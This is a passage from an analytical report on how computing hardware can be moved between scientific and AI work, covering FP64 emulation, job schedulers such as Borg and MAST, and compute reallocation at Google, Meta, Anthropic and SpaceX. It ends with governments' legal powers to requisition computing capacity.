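| 1 | 3.4 | 1.25 | 22 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 1.25 | 33 |

Ernst's argument works well for Rubin, which is faster than an H100 on any program that does fewer than about 10 operations per byte. It fails for the B300, except on programs that do the fewest operations per byte.

Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, measured 131 calculations from 11 scientific programs and benchmarks on an AMD chip. Memory bandwidth limited the speed of most of them. They project that arithmetic speed would instead limit about 50 of the 131 on Rubin, and about 100 on AMD's MI455X, an AI chip with only 5 trillion 64-bit operations per second. But a calculation limited by arithmetic speed on Rubin can still run faster than it did on an older chip, so this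 doesn't show that Rubin is a step backwards.

### Building 64-bit results from 8-bit operations

A chip can also get 64-bit results by combining many low-precision operations. Anyone who has done long multiplication knows the idea. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit multiplications, split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

(12 × 56) × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + (34 × 78) = 7,006,652

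The Ozaki scheme does this for entire matrices. The first version splits every number into slices that fit a short format, multiplies the matrices of slices, then scales and adds the results. With 8-bit whole numbers, it needs seven or eight slices for each matrix, so multiplying two matrices in full could take up to 64 matrix multiplications. The software can skip those too small to affect the result.

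A second version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders. For example, 7 × 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 9 and 6 when divided by 10, and 56 is the only whole number below 90 that does both. Ozaki-II scales the matrices to whole numbers, multiplies their remainders with just one low-precision multiplication for each of 15 or 16 divisors, and reconstructs the full answer from the results.

Świrydowicz and colleagues measured Ozaki-II on three chips. The speeds below are in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. The GB300 is a B300 paired with an Nvidia CPU.

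| Chip | Native, side of 1,024 | Emulated, side of 1,024 | Native, side of 32,768 | Emulated, side of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 38 | 7 | 66 | 134 |
| Nvidia B200 | 27 | 8 | 36 | 127 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 | 5 | 1.1 | 74 |

On large matrices, emulation makes the GB300 67 times as fast, slightly above the H100's rated 64-bit speed. The table's figures for the GB300 use 8-bit floating-point numbers. With 8-bit whole numbers, the usual choice, it reached only 9 trillion operations a second, because Nvidia cut its speed in that format too. On small matrices, the B200 and the MI355X lose most of their speed because preparing the numbers and reassembling the answer takes longer than the multiplication itself. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, who helped to develop the method, also found it slower than native arithmetic for small matrices on a B200 (*Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication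 Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, 2026).

Nvidia is still improving emulation. It rates Rubin at 200 trillion emulated operations per second, six times the chip's native speed. Rubin also has a new 12-bit whole-number format that speeds up the Ozaki scheme, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах*. The same article reports that in Nvidia's tests on a graphics card with very slow native 64-bit arithmetic, emulation was 10 times as fast as native arithmetic for the smallest matrices and 23 times as fast for the largest.

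The main objection is that emulation speeds up only matrix multiplication. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that ten of the 11 programs they examined spend most of their time on something else, such as updating cells in a fluid simulation. They estimate that less than 10% of scientific computing would benefit. They have an interest in this conclusion because they all work at AMD, which plans to sell a chip in 2027 that performs 288 trillion native 64-bit operations per second. They also counted programs without considering how much computer time scientists spend on each. Earlier in the year, one of them, Nicholas Malaya, gave a milder estimate, that emulation offers little to 60 or 70% of scientific workloads.

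Emulation does help in Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*, where the materials-science program Quantum Espresso ran 1.5 times as fast with full accuracy. With fewer bits, it ran nearly three times as fast and the results still agreed to 12 digits. These tests used a graphics card whose native speed is easy to beat. Still, materials science takes up a good deal of supercomputer time, so AMD's 10% may be too low.

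Emulated arithmetic can lose accuracy when a matrix contains both very large and very small numbers. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native arithmetic still gave the same answer, but the emulated answer was badly wrong once the powers ranged from about 2^−34 to 2^34. Abdelfattah, Dongarra, Fasi and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic*, had predicted this kind of failure for the first version of the scheme. Nvidia's software checks the numbers beforehand and, if necessary, uses more bits or switches to native arithmetic, which runs at about 1 trillion operations per second on a B300.

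Emulation also needs extra memory. For the largest matrices that Świrydowicz and colleagues tried, it used about three times as much as native multiplication, and the B200 ran out of memory. Ernst replies that programs typically multiply matrices of a few gigabytes, so the extra memory is small compared with what the whole program uses. One advantage of emulation was that it gave identical results on all three chips, while native 64-bit arithmetic gave slightly different ones.

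Some scientists can avoid most 64-bit work by training an AI model to imitate a simulation. Darío Gil, an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, describes the method in ServerNews' *Американская «Миссия Генезис» будет во многом полагаться на «ненастоящие» FP64-вычисления*. Researchers run a trusted 64-bit simulation many times, train a model on the results, and then use the model instead, which is often 10 to 100 times faster. They still need the original simulation to produce the training examples, so an AI fleet can take over only part of this work.

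### Physics and linear algebra on TPUs

Google's TPUs have no 64-bit circuits, but researchers have used them for scientific work that needs less precision. In 2019 a Google team simulated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, and found that 16-bit arithmetic was precise enough. The magnets have only two states and the simulation relies on random numbers, so small rounding errors have little effect.

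*Large Scale Distributed Linear Algebra With Tensor Processing Units* (Lewis, Beall and colleagues, 2021) describes using 2,048 cores of third-generation TPUs to multiply two matrices with 1,048,576 numbers on a side, in 32-bit format. The multiplication took 2.3 × 10^18 operations and about two minutes, a rate of 19 petaFLOP/s. The team also solved systems of equations and did other standard matrix calculations on the same machines. For comparison, the Titan supercomputer reached 17.6 petaFLOP/s on the Linpack test, though in 64-bit format.

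TPUs are best at matrix multiplication, and these had a fast network of their own. Lewis and colleagues also had to arrange the other calculations so that each core spent most of its time multiplying large matrices. In 2022, researchers from the same project used 512 TPU cores to calculate how electrons behave in a cluster of more than 10,000 water molecules. This kind of quantum chemistry also consists mostly of matrix calculations. The experiments are good evidence that part of an AI fleet can do serious physics, but they provide very little evidence about simulations that can't use matrix multiplication.

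### Language models on scientific computers

Moving work in the other direction is easier, because a chip designed for 64-bit arithmetic usually handles shorter formats too. Frontier has 9,408 nodes, each with four AMD chips. Each chip has two processors that programs treat as separate GPUs, which makes 75,264 GPUs, according to *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024). Each GPU is rated at 191.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

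*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports how much of that speed training actually used:

| Size of model | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 billion parameters | 73.5 | 38% |
| 175 billion parameters | 69.2 | 36% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 61.2 | 32% |

The trillion-parameter test ran for only ten steps, so it measured speed and didn't produce a useful model. For comparison, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 163 trillion operations per second per A100 for a model of the same size, or 52% of the chip's rated speed.

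Much of this difference comes from the ratings. In a simple test with very large matrices, *Democratizing AI* measured 125 trillion operations per second on a Frontier GPU, or 65% of its rated speed, and 280 trillion on an A100. Training the trillion-parameter model reached 49% of the measured speed on Frontier GPUs and 58% on A100s. Frontier's network is also slower relative to its chips than the networks of machines built for AI.

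Frontier's bigger limitation is its size. Its GPUs together have the 16-bit speed of about 14,600 H100s. If the entire machine trained at 32% of its rated speed, a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, on the scale of GPT-4, would take 50 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take more than three years. A government willing to set the science aside could therefore train a respectable language model on a scientific supercomputer, but not one that competes with the leading developers' models.

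Ordinary server processors can do useful inference, especially for one user at a time. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a CPU with a peak of 1 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 50 billion bytes per second, so its ridge point is 20 operations per byte. It would need at least a third of a second to read the 16 GB model, so it could write about three tokens per second. Storing the parameters in 4 bits each would raise that to 12. Nvidia's new Vera CPU has a bandwidth of 1.2 trillion bytes per second, enough for 75 tokens per second in 16-bit format, about a third of the H100's limit.

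Servers often have far more memory than accelerators do. A Vera CPU can have 1.5 TB, enough to hold a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters, which would need at least 13 H100s. But CPUs gain much less from serving many users at once, because they soon reach their arithmetic limit, and they are far too slow to train large models. Google's entire 2012 fleet, at the estimated 40 petaFLOP/s, would have taken 16 years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, even at full speed and with a perfect network.

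### Mining hardware

Bitcoin-mining chips can't be used for AI. They repeat one calculation, called SHA-256, which scrambles a block of data by adding, shifting and comparing bits. They have no circuits for multiplying matrices and nowhere to store a model.

People mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly on ordinary graphics cards until September 2022, when it switched to a system that needs no mining. Before the switch, its miners were making about 900 trillion mining attempts per second. A common card such as Nvidia's RTX 3070 could make about 60 million, so the total was equivalent to about 15 million cards. The real number of cards was smaller because some miners used machines made only for Ethereum.

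A card had to read about 8,000 bytes from memory for each attempt, so the miners' combined memory bandwidth was about 7 × 10^18 bytes per second, equal to that of 2.2 million H100s. But an RTX 3070 has only 8 GB of memory, half of what the 16 GB model needs, and miners often connected their cards to the rest of the computer by a very slow link. The cards could run small models or make images one at a time, but training a large model on them would have been impractical.

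Nobody seems to have counted how many of the cards went into AI work. Hive, one of the larger mining companies, said it had about 38,000 Nvidia cards that it wanted to use for AI and other cloud computing. That is about 0.25% of 15 million. Other owners sold their cards to gamers or mined smaller currencies. CoreWeave also began as an Ethereum miner, but it had started renting out GPUs before the change, and it bought nearly all of its current chips for AI.

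Mining sites have proved more useful than mining chips because the sites already have large electricity connections. In 2024 Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, agreed to convert about 200 megawatts of its sites for CoreWeave. At Epoch AI's ratio for Hopper chips, that much power would run roughly 140,000 H100e. The conversion meant removing the mining machines and adding better cooling, backup power and fast networks.

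### Chips for inference alone

Some AI chips are now nearly as specialised as mining chips. In 2026, Nvidia began selling racks of Groq 3 chips to work alongside its Rubin GPUs. The Groq chip is for inference, while Rubin does both training and inference, as Tom's Hardware explains in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. According to Hashrate Index, each Groq chip has only about 500 MB of memory, but it is on the chip and delivers about 80 trillion bytes per second, almost four times Rubin's bandwidth.

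Such a chip is attractive because it can read a model quickly. By the roofline model, 32 Groq chips sharing the 16 GB model take about 6 millionths of a second to read it, compared with 4,800 millionths for one H100. Passing results between the chips takes extra time, so the real gain is much smaller. NVIDIA projects that adding Groq racks to Rubin racks will raise output per megawatt by up to 35 times for the largest models, but this is the seller's forecast for favourable cases.

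The design that makes Groq chips this fast also makes them less flexible. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters fits on four Rubin GPUs but needs about 2,000 Groq chips. Training it in the usual way takes 16 times as much memory, or about 32,000 Groq chips just for storage. A developer that buys these chips is betting that it will have enough customers to keep them busy.

AMD is offering separate chips for AI and science. The MI455X, the AI chip, does 40.3 quadrillion operations per second at 4 bits but only 5 trillion at 64 bits. The MI430X, the science chip from the same family, does 9.2 quadrillion at 4 bits and 288 trillion at 64 bits, according to Tom's Hardware in *AMD attacks Nvidia's FP64 emulation at SC26* (2026) and *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive*. A laboratory that buys the MI430X gives up about three-quarters of the AI speed. An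 AI company that buys the MI455X gives up 98% of the 64-bit speed, which it probably won't miss unless it later wants to rent the chips to scientists.

Chips sold for training can also do inference, because training includes running the model on every batch of data, but inference may cost more on them than on chips designed for it. Amazon's Trainium, despite its name, does both. A developer can therefore move its training chips to inference when it needs to serve customers, but it can't count on moving inference-only chips to training. If a quarter of its computing power is in inference-only chips, at most three-quarters is available for an ordinary training run.

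Inference-only chips can still help with reinforcement learning, where generating attempts at problems can take most of the compute, as it did for INTELLECT-2. A developer could generate the attempts on its inference chips and keep its GPUs for updating the model, as long as the inference chips can load each new version quickly enough.

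## Moving capacity from one job to another

Chips that suit a new job are usually busy with an old one. The scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, has to stop the old job or wait for it to finish. Engineers have to copy the new job's data and model files to the machines, and rewrite its software if the chips are unfamiliar. People who relied on the old job get less of it, and if they have a contract, the machines' owner must honour, renegotiate or break it. The technical steps take minutes or hours on a well-run fleet, but a contract can tie up machines for years.

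### Google's Borg

By 2015 Google had been moving machines between jobs automatically for more than ten years. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Borg, the scheduler that runs nearly all its work. Borg manages machines in groups called cells, typically of about 10,000 machines each. Every job has a priority in one of four bands, which from highest to lowest are monitoring, production, batch and best effort. Production jobs include Gmail and web search, which have to respond within a fraction of a second. Batch jobs take from seconds to days, and a delay does them little harm.

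If a production job needs room, Borg preempts lower-priority tasks, which means it kills them, starting with the lowest priority, and puts them back in the queue. A task gets a warning about 80% of the time, so that it can save its work. Production jobs can't preempt one another, because each displaced job might then displace the next. Borg moves outside customers' virtual machines (rented shares of a computer) to other hardware instead of killing them, as it can with Google's own tasks.

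Borg usually assigns the waiting tasks in less than half a second. The median task starts about 25 seconds after submission, and most of that time is spent copying the program to the machine. In experiments, working out a new place for every task in a cell took a few minutes.

Priority determines which job gets a machine, but teams also need a quota, which limits how much they can ask for over a period of months. At the lowest priority, everyone has unlimited quota, though their jobs may never run. Google doesn't hand out more production quota than a cell has machines. A manager who wanted half of a cell for one important project would therefore have to take production quota away from other teams, a decision made by people rather than by Borg.

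Much of the capacity that Borg moves between jobs comes from services that reserve enough for their busiest moments but use much less the rest of the time. Borg estimates what each task will need, adds a safety margin, and lets batch jobs temporarily use the rest. About 20% of the work in a typical cell ran on this reclaimed capacity. Verma and colleagues calculated that a typical cell would need 20 to 30% more machines if Google ran production and batch work on separate machines, as many companies did.

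Even so, a lot of capacity stood idle. *Flex* (2020) analyses records that Google published for one cluster in May 2011, and finds that jobs used an average of 43% of its processor capacity and 50% of its memory. Production jobs took about 60% of the processor time in use in a representative cell. If that also held for the 2011 cluster, production jobs used only about a quarter of its processor capacity on average.

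Google could not have permanently given the other three-quarters to something else, because its services would have failed at their next peak. Other work can use this reserve only if Google can take it back within seconds. That suited Exacycle very well because its protein simulations were short and separate. A tightly coupled job would get much less out of the same reserve, because it has to stop and restart whenever it loses a machine.

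Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020), in *Borg*, found that Google had come to overcommit its capacity more than before and to run more low-priority batch work. They also found that the largest 1% of jobs used over 99% of the resources. Google could therefore free almost a whole cell by stopping that 1%, but those are presumably the jobs their owners would fight hardest to keep.

### Meta's MAST

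Borg's published figures mostly cover ordinary processors. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent system at Meta, which schedules AI training jobs on roughly 100,000 GPUs in tens of regions. Engineers at Meta used to choose the region themselves. In the most overloaded region, high-priority jobs requested 2.63 times as many GPUs as it had, while other regions had some to spare. MAST chooses the region automatically, which lowered the ratio in the most overloaded region to 0.98.

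Each team has a priority and a quota. A team that has used up its quota can still submit jobs, but they run at the lowest priority, and MAST stops them when a more important job arrives. Before stopping a job, MAST saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the job can resume. The average workload is interrupted this way once.

MAST keeps 98% of the GPUs assigned to jobs, so a new project nearly always displaces an existing one. Fewer than 7% of workloads were in the lowest three of the seven priority levels. This is a share of workloads, not of GPUs, but it suggests that anyone who wanted a large part of the fleet would have to stop work that Meta had ranked fairly high.

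A GPU that a job has reserved may still be waiting for data or for other GPUs, so the 98% figure doesn't measure useful work. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) splits the efficiency of Google's TPUs into three parts: the share of time that jobs have all the machines they need, the share of that time that produces progress they keep, and how close the program comes to the chips' ideal speed. Multiplying the three gives the overall efficiency, so if they were, for example, 95%, 90% and 50%, the fleet would do about 43% of the work it could do in theory. Moving jobs lowers the second figure, because a job that stops without warning loses all progress since its last checkpoint.

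Distance matters more at Meta than in a single Borg cell because the links between Meta's regions have about a tenth of the capacity of those within a region. A planned transfer of training data between regions takes 2.1 hours at the median and 4.9 hours for the slowest 1%. Meta avoids most of the waiting by copying data in advance, which leaves fewer than one workload in a thousand waiting for data. To do this, it moves hundreds of petabytes a day between regions and keeps extra copies that add 75 to 125% to its storage. A project that brought entirely new data would not benefit from this advance copying.

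MAST handles only training. Meta runs its online services in separate clusters, and another program moves machines between those clusters and the training clusters, revising its plan about every half hour.

### How long each step takes

*ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for lending out inference GPUs, notes that a training job can usually tolerate several minutes without its machines, but a model answering users has to be back within seconds. The table lists this with the other delays.

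| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which jobs to stop | About 5 thousandths of a second | Choudhury and colleagues |
| Starting an ordinary task at Google | 25 seconds | Verma and colleagues |
| Starting a training job at Meta | 2.5 minutes, or 10 or more for the largest language models | Choudhury and colleagues |
| Giving a lent machine back to its users | Seconds | *ModelLess* |
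| Moving training data to another region | 2 to 5 hours | Choudhury and colleagues |
| Installing chips that have arrived | Weeks to 3 months | CoreWeave, cited by Epoch AI |
| Waiting for a cloud contract to end | Typically up to 5 years | SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI |

The table omits the time needed to adapt software because it varies too much for a single figure to be useful. A company that already runs its models on both TPUs and Nvidia chips may need almost no time. At the other extreme, scientists still don't seem to use the matrix circuits in Intel's server processors for simulation.

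### Between customers and research

For OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest possible transfer is between answering customers and doing research. If a developer stops a fraction f of its inference and gives the machines to research, its research capacity grows by a factor of

1 + f × (inference share ÷ research share)

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so closing every service would have doubled its research compute at most, and moving a fifth of the inference machines to research would have raised it by 20%. OpenAI's fleet had been growing fourfold a year, so a doubling equaled about six months of growth. Closing every service would also have ended OpenAI's income from customers while it still owed its cloud bill, which had reached a rate of about $24 billion a year.

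Anthropic would have gained even less by cutting off its paying customers. Serving them took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so cutting them all off would have increased the capacity for everything else by no more than about 37%, assuming that computing power is proportional to spending. Moving capacity the other way would have had a much larger effect. By stopping research, OpenAI could have doubled its capacity to serve customers, and Anthropic could have nearly quadrupled its own.

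OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that the company took computing power from research in the spring of 2025 to keep up with demand for its wildly popular new image generator. He regretted the effect on later work. Google moved capacity from one research project to another, as the earlier account of Noam Shazeer's departure shows. Neither company has said how many chips it moved, so these cases are evidence that managers can and do move capacity, but not of much more.

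Taking capacity from services is harder when they are growing. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, had told staff that the company needed to double its serving capacity every six months. At that rate, capacity would grow about a thousandfold in five years, which is the target he gave. If a company growing this fast moved half its inference machines to research, its serving capacity would fall to its level six months earlier, and it would have to refuse or slow down service for the users it had gained since.

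A developer can lend out its inference machines for a few hours without much harm. *DeltaServe* (2026) explains that companies size their inference fleets for peaks in demand, so much of the capacity is idle between them. It proposes using the idle capacity for fine-tuning, in which a developer makes small adjustments to a finished model. The number of requests can change within a fraction of a second, so the software has to slow or pause the fine-tuning just as quickly. An earlier system called Lyra lends whole idle inference GPUs to training jobs that can run on a varying number of GPUs, and takes them back when user demand rises.

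The best evidence that this works at scale comes from *Valve* (2026), which lets urgent requests and work that can wait share the same GPUs. *Valve* reports that this raised average use by 34.6% on a working cluster of 8,054 GPUs, saving 2,170 GPUs, or about 27% of the cluster. If a developer saved the same share of 870,000 H100e of inference capacity, about what OpenAI had, it would free the equivalent of roughly 230,000 H100e for other work without shutting anything down. This assumes that the developer's machines started out as idle as that cluster, which outsiders can't check.

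A large part of reinforcement learning is inference that can wait, in which the model attempts problems. An inference machine can run these attempts with the software it already has, as long as it receives each new version of the model. If a user needs the machine back, the training run loses only a few attempts. Adjusting the model still needs a group of closely connected machines.

Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips, with 80,000 making attempts and 20,000 adjusting the model, the same four-to-one ratio as INTELLECT-2. At night, 80,000 inference chips become free. If they all make attempts, and the developer moves 16,000 of its own chips from making attempts to adjusting the model, 144,000 chips make attempts and 36,000 adjust the model. The run then goes 1.8 times as fast. If the developer didn't move those 16,000 chips, the 20,000 adjusting the model would be too few to use most of the extra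 attempts.

The main objection to all these schemes is that they don't suit the largest jobs. *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) notes that training and serving large language models both need big, fixed groups of machines that exchange data constantly. Companies give both the highest priority, so a few huge jobs occupy most of a cluster, and no higher-priority job exists to displace them automatically. Spare capacity is reassigned automatically every day, but moving half the fleet requires someone senior to decide to stop one of those jobs.

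### What Google could turn to one project

Google is the hardest case to judge because it has the most chips and the most other uses for them. It had about 3.42 million H100e running at the end of 2025. The table, based on the earlier estimates, ranks the parts of this capacity by how easily Google could move them to a single research project.

| Part of the running fleet | Million H100e | Running total | What Google would lose |
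|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and consumer Gemini | 0.97 | 0.97 | Other AI research, then its chatbot and AI answers in search |
| Advertising and other internal products | 0.74 | 1.71 | Advertising income, and the quality of maps, translation and so on |
| Gemini for businesses | 0.60 | 2.31 | Income and the trust of business customers |
| Outside cloud customers | 1.11 | 3.42 | Rent, damages and much of the cloud business |

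DeepMind's research machines are the least disruptive to move to other work, because no customer depends on them. If research used half of DeepMind's compute, as it did at OpenAI, that would be about 0.8 million H100e. Only about 0.17 million would then remain for consumers who use Gemini, which seems too little. Research probably used less than half, or DeepMind had more of Google's internal machines than Epoch AI assumes.

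To price the second row, compare the chips' value to Google with the cost of renting the same number. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, 0.74 million H100e would cost

740,000 × 8,760 hours × $1.70 = about $11 billion a year

Epoch AI describes Google's advertising business as similar in revenue to Meta's, which brings in over $200 billion a year. If taking the chips away from advertising cost Google more than about 5% of that much revenue, it would do better to leave them there and rent others. The break-even point rises to nearly 15% at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX for capacity in 2026. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of its growth in 2025, so a loss that large is quite possible. These estimates ignore the costs Google would avoid when it lost the revenue, and they assume it could find enough chips to rent.

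If Google took machines from outside customers, it would lose their rent, about $16.5 billion a year at $1.70 per H100e-hour. Customers could also claim damages, which courts usually set at the cost of putting the customer in the position the contract promised. If replacement chips cost $4.50 per H100e-hour, the damages would be $2.80. The lost rent and damages would add up to the replacement price, so Google would save nothing by breaking the contracts instead of renting from another provider. A contract that caps damages would make a breach cheaper, but the breach would still hurt Google's reputation with customers.

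Google could therefore redirect about 1.7 million H100e, half of its running fleet and 11% of the world's, without taking any from Cloud customers. This is the most reliable figure in the table because it depends on Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute served Cloud, and not on the guesses about DeepMind. If Cloud's share was 45% or 55%, the figure would be 1.9 or 1.5 million. The size of the running fleet matters more, since Epoch AI's interval of 2.62 to 4.55 million gives a range of 1.3 to 2.3 million.

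The guesses do affect how the rest divides. DeepMind may have had between 20% and 60% of the Cloud half, which puts Gemini for businesses at 0.34 to 1.03 million H100e. Google could then take a total of 2.1 to 2.7 million while still supplying outside customers. DeepMind's share of the internal half, estimated at 57%, could be as low as 40% or as high as 80%. That would leave 1.03 million or 0.34 million for advertising and other products, and Google would gain little from taking the smaller amount.

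A single project might not be able to use all 1.7 million H100e in the internal half of Google's capacity. The machines are in many places, and about three-quarters of Google's total capacity is in TPUs, with the rest in Nvidia chips. If the internal half has the same mix, a program that runs only on TPUs could use about 1.3 million H100e.

Google also had 1.56 million H100e in chips that it had bought but not yet installed. No one was using them, so assigning them to a new project would take capacity only from customers who were waiting for them. Google planned to give just over half of its 2026 compute to Cloud. If it divided the uninstalled chips the same way, it would have somewhat less than 0.8 million H100e for its own use within a few months, about as much as it would free by shutting down the AI behind its adverts.

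### Meta's chips for recommending videos

Meta is the best-known example of a company that used chips for something other than what it bought them for. In 2022 it was trying to catch up with TikTok and didn't have enough GPUs to recommend videos from strangers in Reels, its short-video feature. Mark Zuckerberg told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta then ordered enough GPUs for Reels and doubled the order, so that it wouldn't run short again if an unforeseen need arose. Meta later used the extra GPUs for large language models.

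Meta used the spare half of a large chip order for language models, and Reels kept its own chips. Zuckerberg's account is better evidence for the value of buying more chips than needed than for the claim, often drawn from it, that a fleet can switch to different work overnight.

Meta's chips suited both recommendation systems and language models. According to Epoch AI, Meta's recommendation systems are large transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. A company that had bought chips for a very different kind of calculation would have had a harder time moving them to language models.

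Meta also began its language-model work with a modest share of its computing power. In 2024 it announced two clusters of 24,000 H100s each, together about 8% of the Nvidia computing power it expected to own by the end of the year, which was equivalent to 600,000 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 H100s followed, and Epoch AI guesses that Meta didn't share it with the people who work on recommendations.

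Since then Meta seems to have changed the balance mainly by deciding where new chips go. Epoch AI's estimates for its running fleet are:

| Use of Meta's own running chips | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | 248,000 | 892,000 | 3.6-fold |
| Recommendations and other uses | 314,000 | 828,000 | 2.6-fold |

The laboratory's share rose from 45% to 52%, yet the other uses had far more chips at the end than at the start. Both shares are rough guesses, and the real ones could have moved more or less. But the recommendation systems would have ended up with fewer chips only if the laboratory had taken more than four-fifths of the fleet, because they started with 314,000 H100e and Meta had 1.72 million running a year later.

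Meta says its staff draw up a capacity plan and senior managers weigh the expected returns before approving it. Meta orders the servers and brings them online only after that approval. If a fleet triples in a year, two-thirds of the machines at the end of the year are new and can be assigned without taking them from anyone. When a fleet grows slowly, a company that wants to change direction has to take machines from existing users.

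### The Colossus 1 lease

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, and part of the newer Colossus 2, from SpaceX, whose own AI laboratory had used both until then. Epoch AI estimated Colossus 1's capacity at around 300,000 H100e when it first reported the deal, and later at about 280,000. The original price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which would have totalled $45 billion over three years. The price has since risen along with the amount of capacity rented.

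The handover of Colossus 1 to Anthropic can't have taken long, because by the middle of the year Epoch AI was already subtracting the site from the computing power SpaceXAI could use. SpaceX had needed about five months, from September 2024 to February 2025, just to bring the site's second 100,000 GPUs into operation. Anthropic got a finished site, and its models already ran on Nvidia chips. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone added 23% to that.

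Speed came at a price. If the $15 billion a year had paid for Colossus 1 alone, it would have been

$15 billion ÷ (276,000 H100e × 8,760 hours) = about $6.20 per H100e-hour

The payment also covered an undisclosed part of Colossus 2, so the real rate was lower. At $4.50 an hour, the rate in Google's later deal with SpaceX, the payment would cover about 380,000 H100e, including roughly 100,000 in Colossus 2. The summer before, an H100 on a long contract had cost about $1.30 an hour. According to Epoch AI, rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

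SpaceXAI gave up half of the Colossus capacity it had at the end of 2025 under the lease. As at Meta, new chips made it much easier to give up old ones. By April 2026 SpaceX had switched on another 110,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, or 278,000 H100e, almost exactly the capacity of Colossus 1. With further growth, SpaceXAI still had around 1.1 million H100e by the middle of the year, more than before the lease.

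The transfer was also unusually simple because it involved one owner, one new tenant and an entire building, and the owner had no outside customers there to remove. It's a good guide to how fast compute can move when both sides want the deal, but not to how fast a government or a rival could obtain the same machines against the owner's wishes.

### Contracts for capacity that isn't ready

Contracts slow down companies that need more compute as well as those that want their machines back. In 2025 Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031 and a six-year, $10 billion deal with Google. Epoch AI calculates from CoreWeave's accounts that in early 2026 Meta was paying CoreWeave no more than about a third of the full rate, because the rest of the capacity wasn't available yet.

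Such contracts are also hard to leave. At the end of 2025, Meta reported $30 billion of non-cancelable commitments for 2026, covering cloud capacity and other things. A company that rents more machines than it needs therefore has a strong reason to use them for other work, and it may be allowed to rent them to another company.

### Powers of governments

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the American government's main legal tool for getting its orders filled first. Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts that serve the national defence and to fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. The act protects companies from claims for damages if they break other contracts to obey such an order. In principle, a president could order a cloud company to supply a government project first, and customers who lost their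 machines could not sue the company for the loss.

The Defense Department routinely uses these priority ratings when it buys equipment. Presidents have also used the act in civilian emergencies. In January 2001 Bill Clinton ordered suppliers to keep selling natural gas to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. In March 2020 Donald Trump invoked the act to make General Motors produce ventilators for COVID-19 patients, and the company finished its order of 30,000 about five months later.

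Joe Biden applied the act to AI in an October 2023 executive order. It required companies to report very large training runs, as well as any cluster that had a fast enough network and could do more than 10^20 operations per second for training AI. About 50,000 H100 chips would reach that speed using 8-bit operations. The order didn't let officials decide what the machines ran, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

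Using the act to take over compute would be difficult for several reasons. Under the regulations, a company may turn down a priority order for a service it doesn't provide, so these orders work better on Amazon or Microsoft, which already rent out chips, than on a company that keeps all its chips for itself. For such a company, the president would have to rely on his power to allocate facilities, which is broader but which presidents have used much less in recent decades. Most of the act also lapses unless Congress renews it every few years. And an order for computing time wouldn't give the government a model to run on the machines or secure the engineers' goodwill.

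Other countries have broader emergency powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary regulations that requisition property, with or without compensation. Parliament has to approve the regulations within a week, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Thirty days would be enough to run an urgent batch of simulations on requisitioned computers, but the largest training runs take longer. Ministers chose not to use this power during the pandemic. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has declared a mobilisation.
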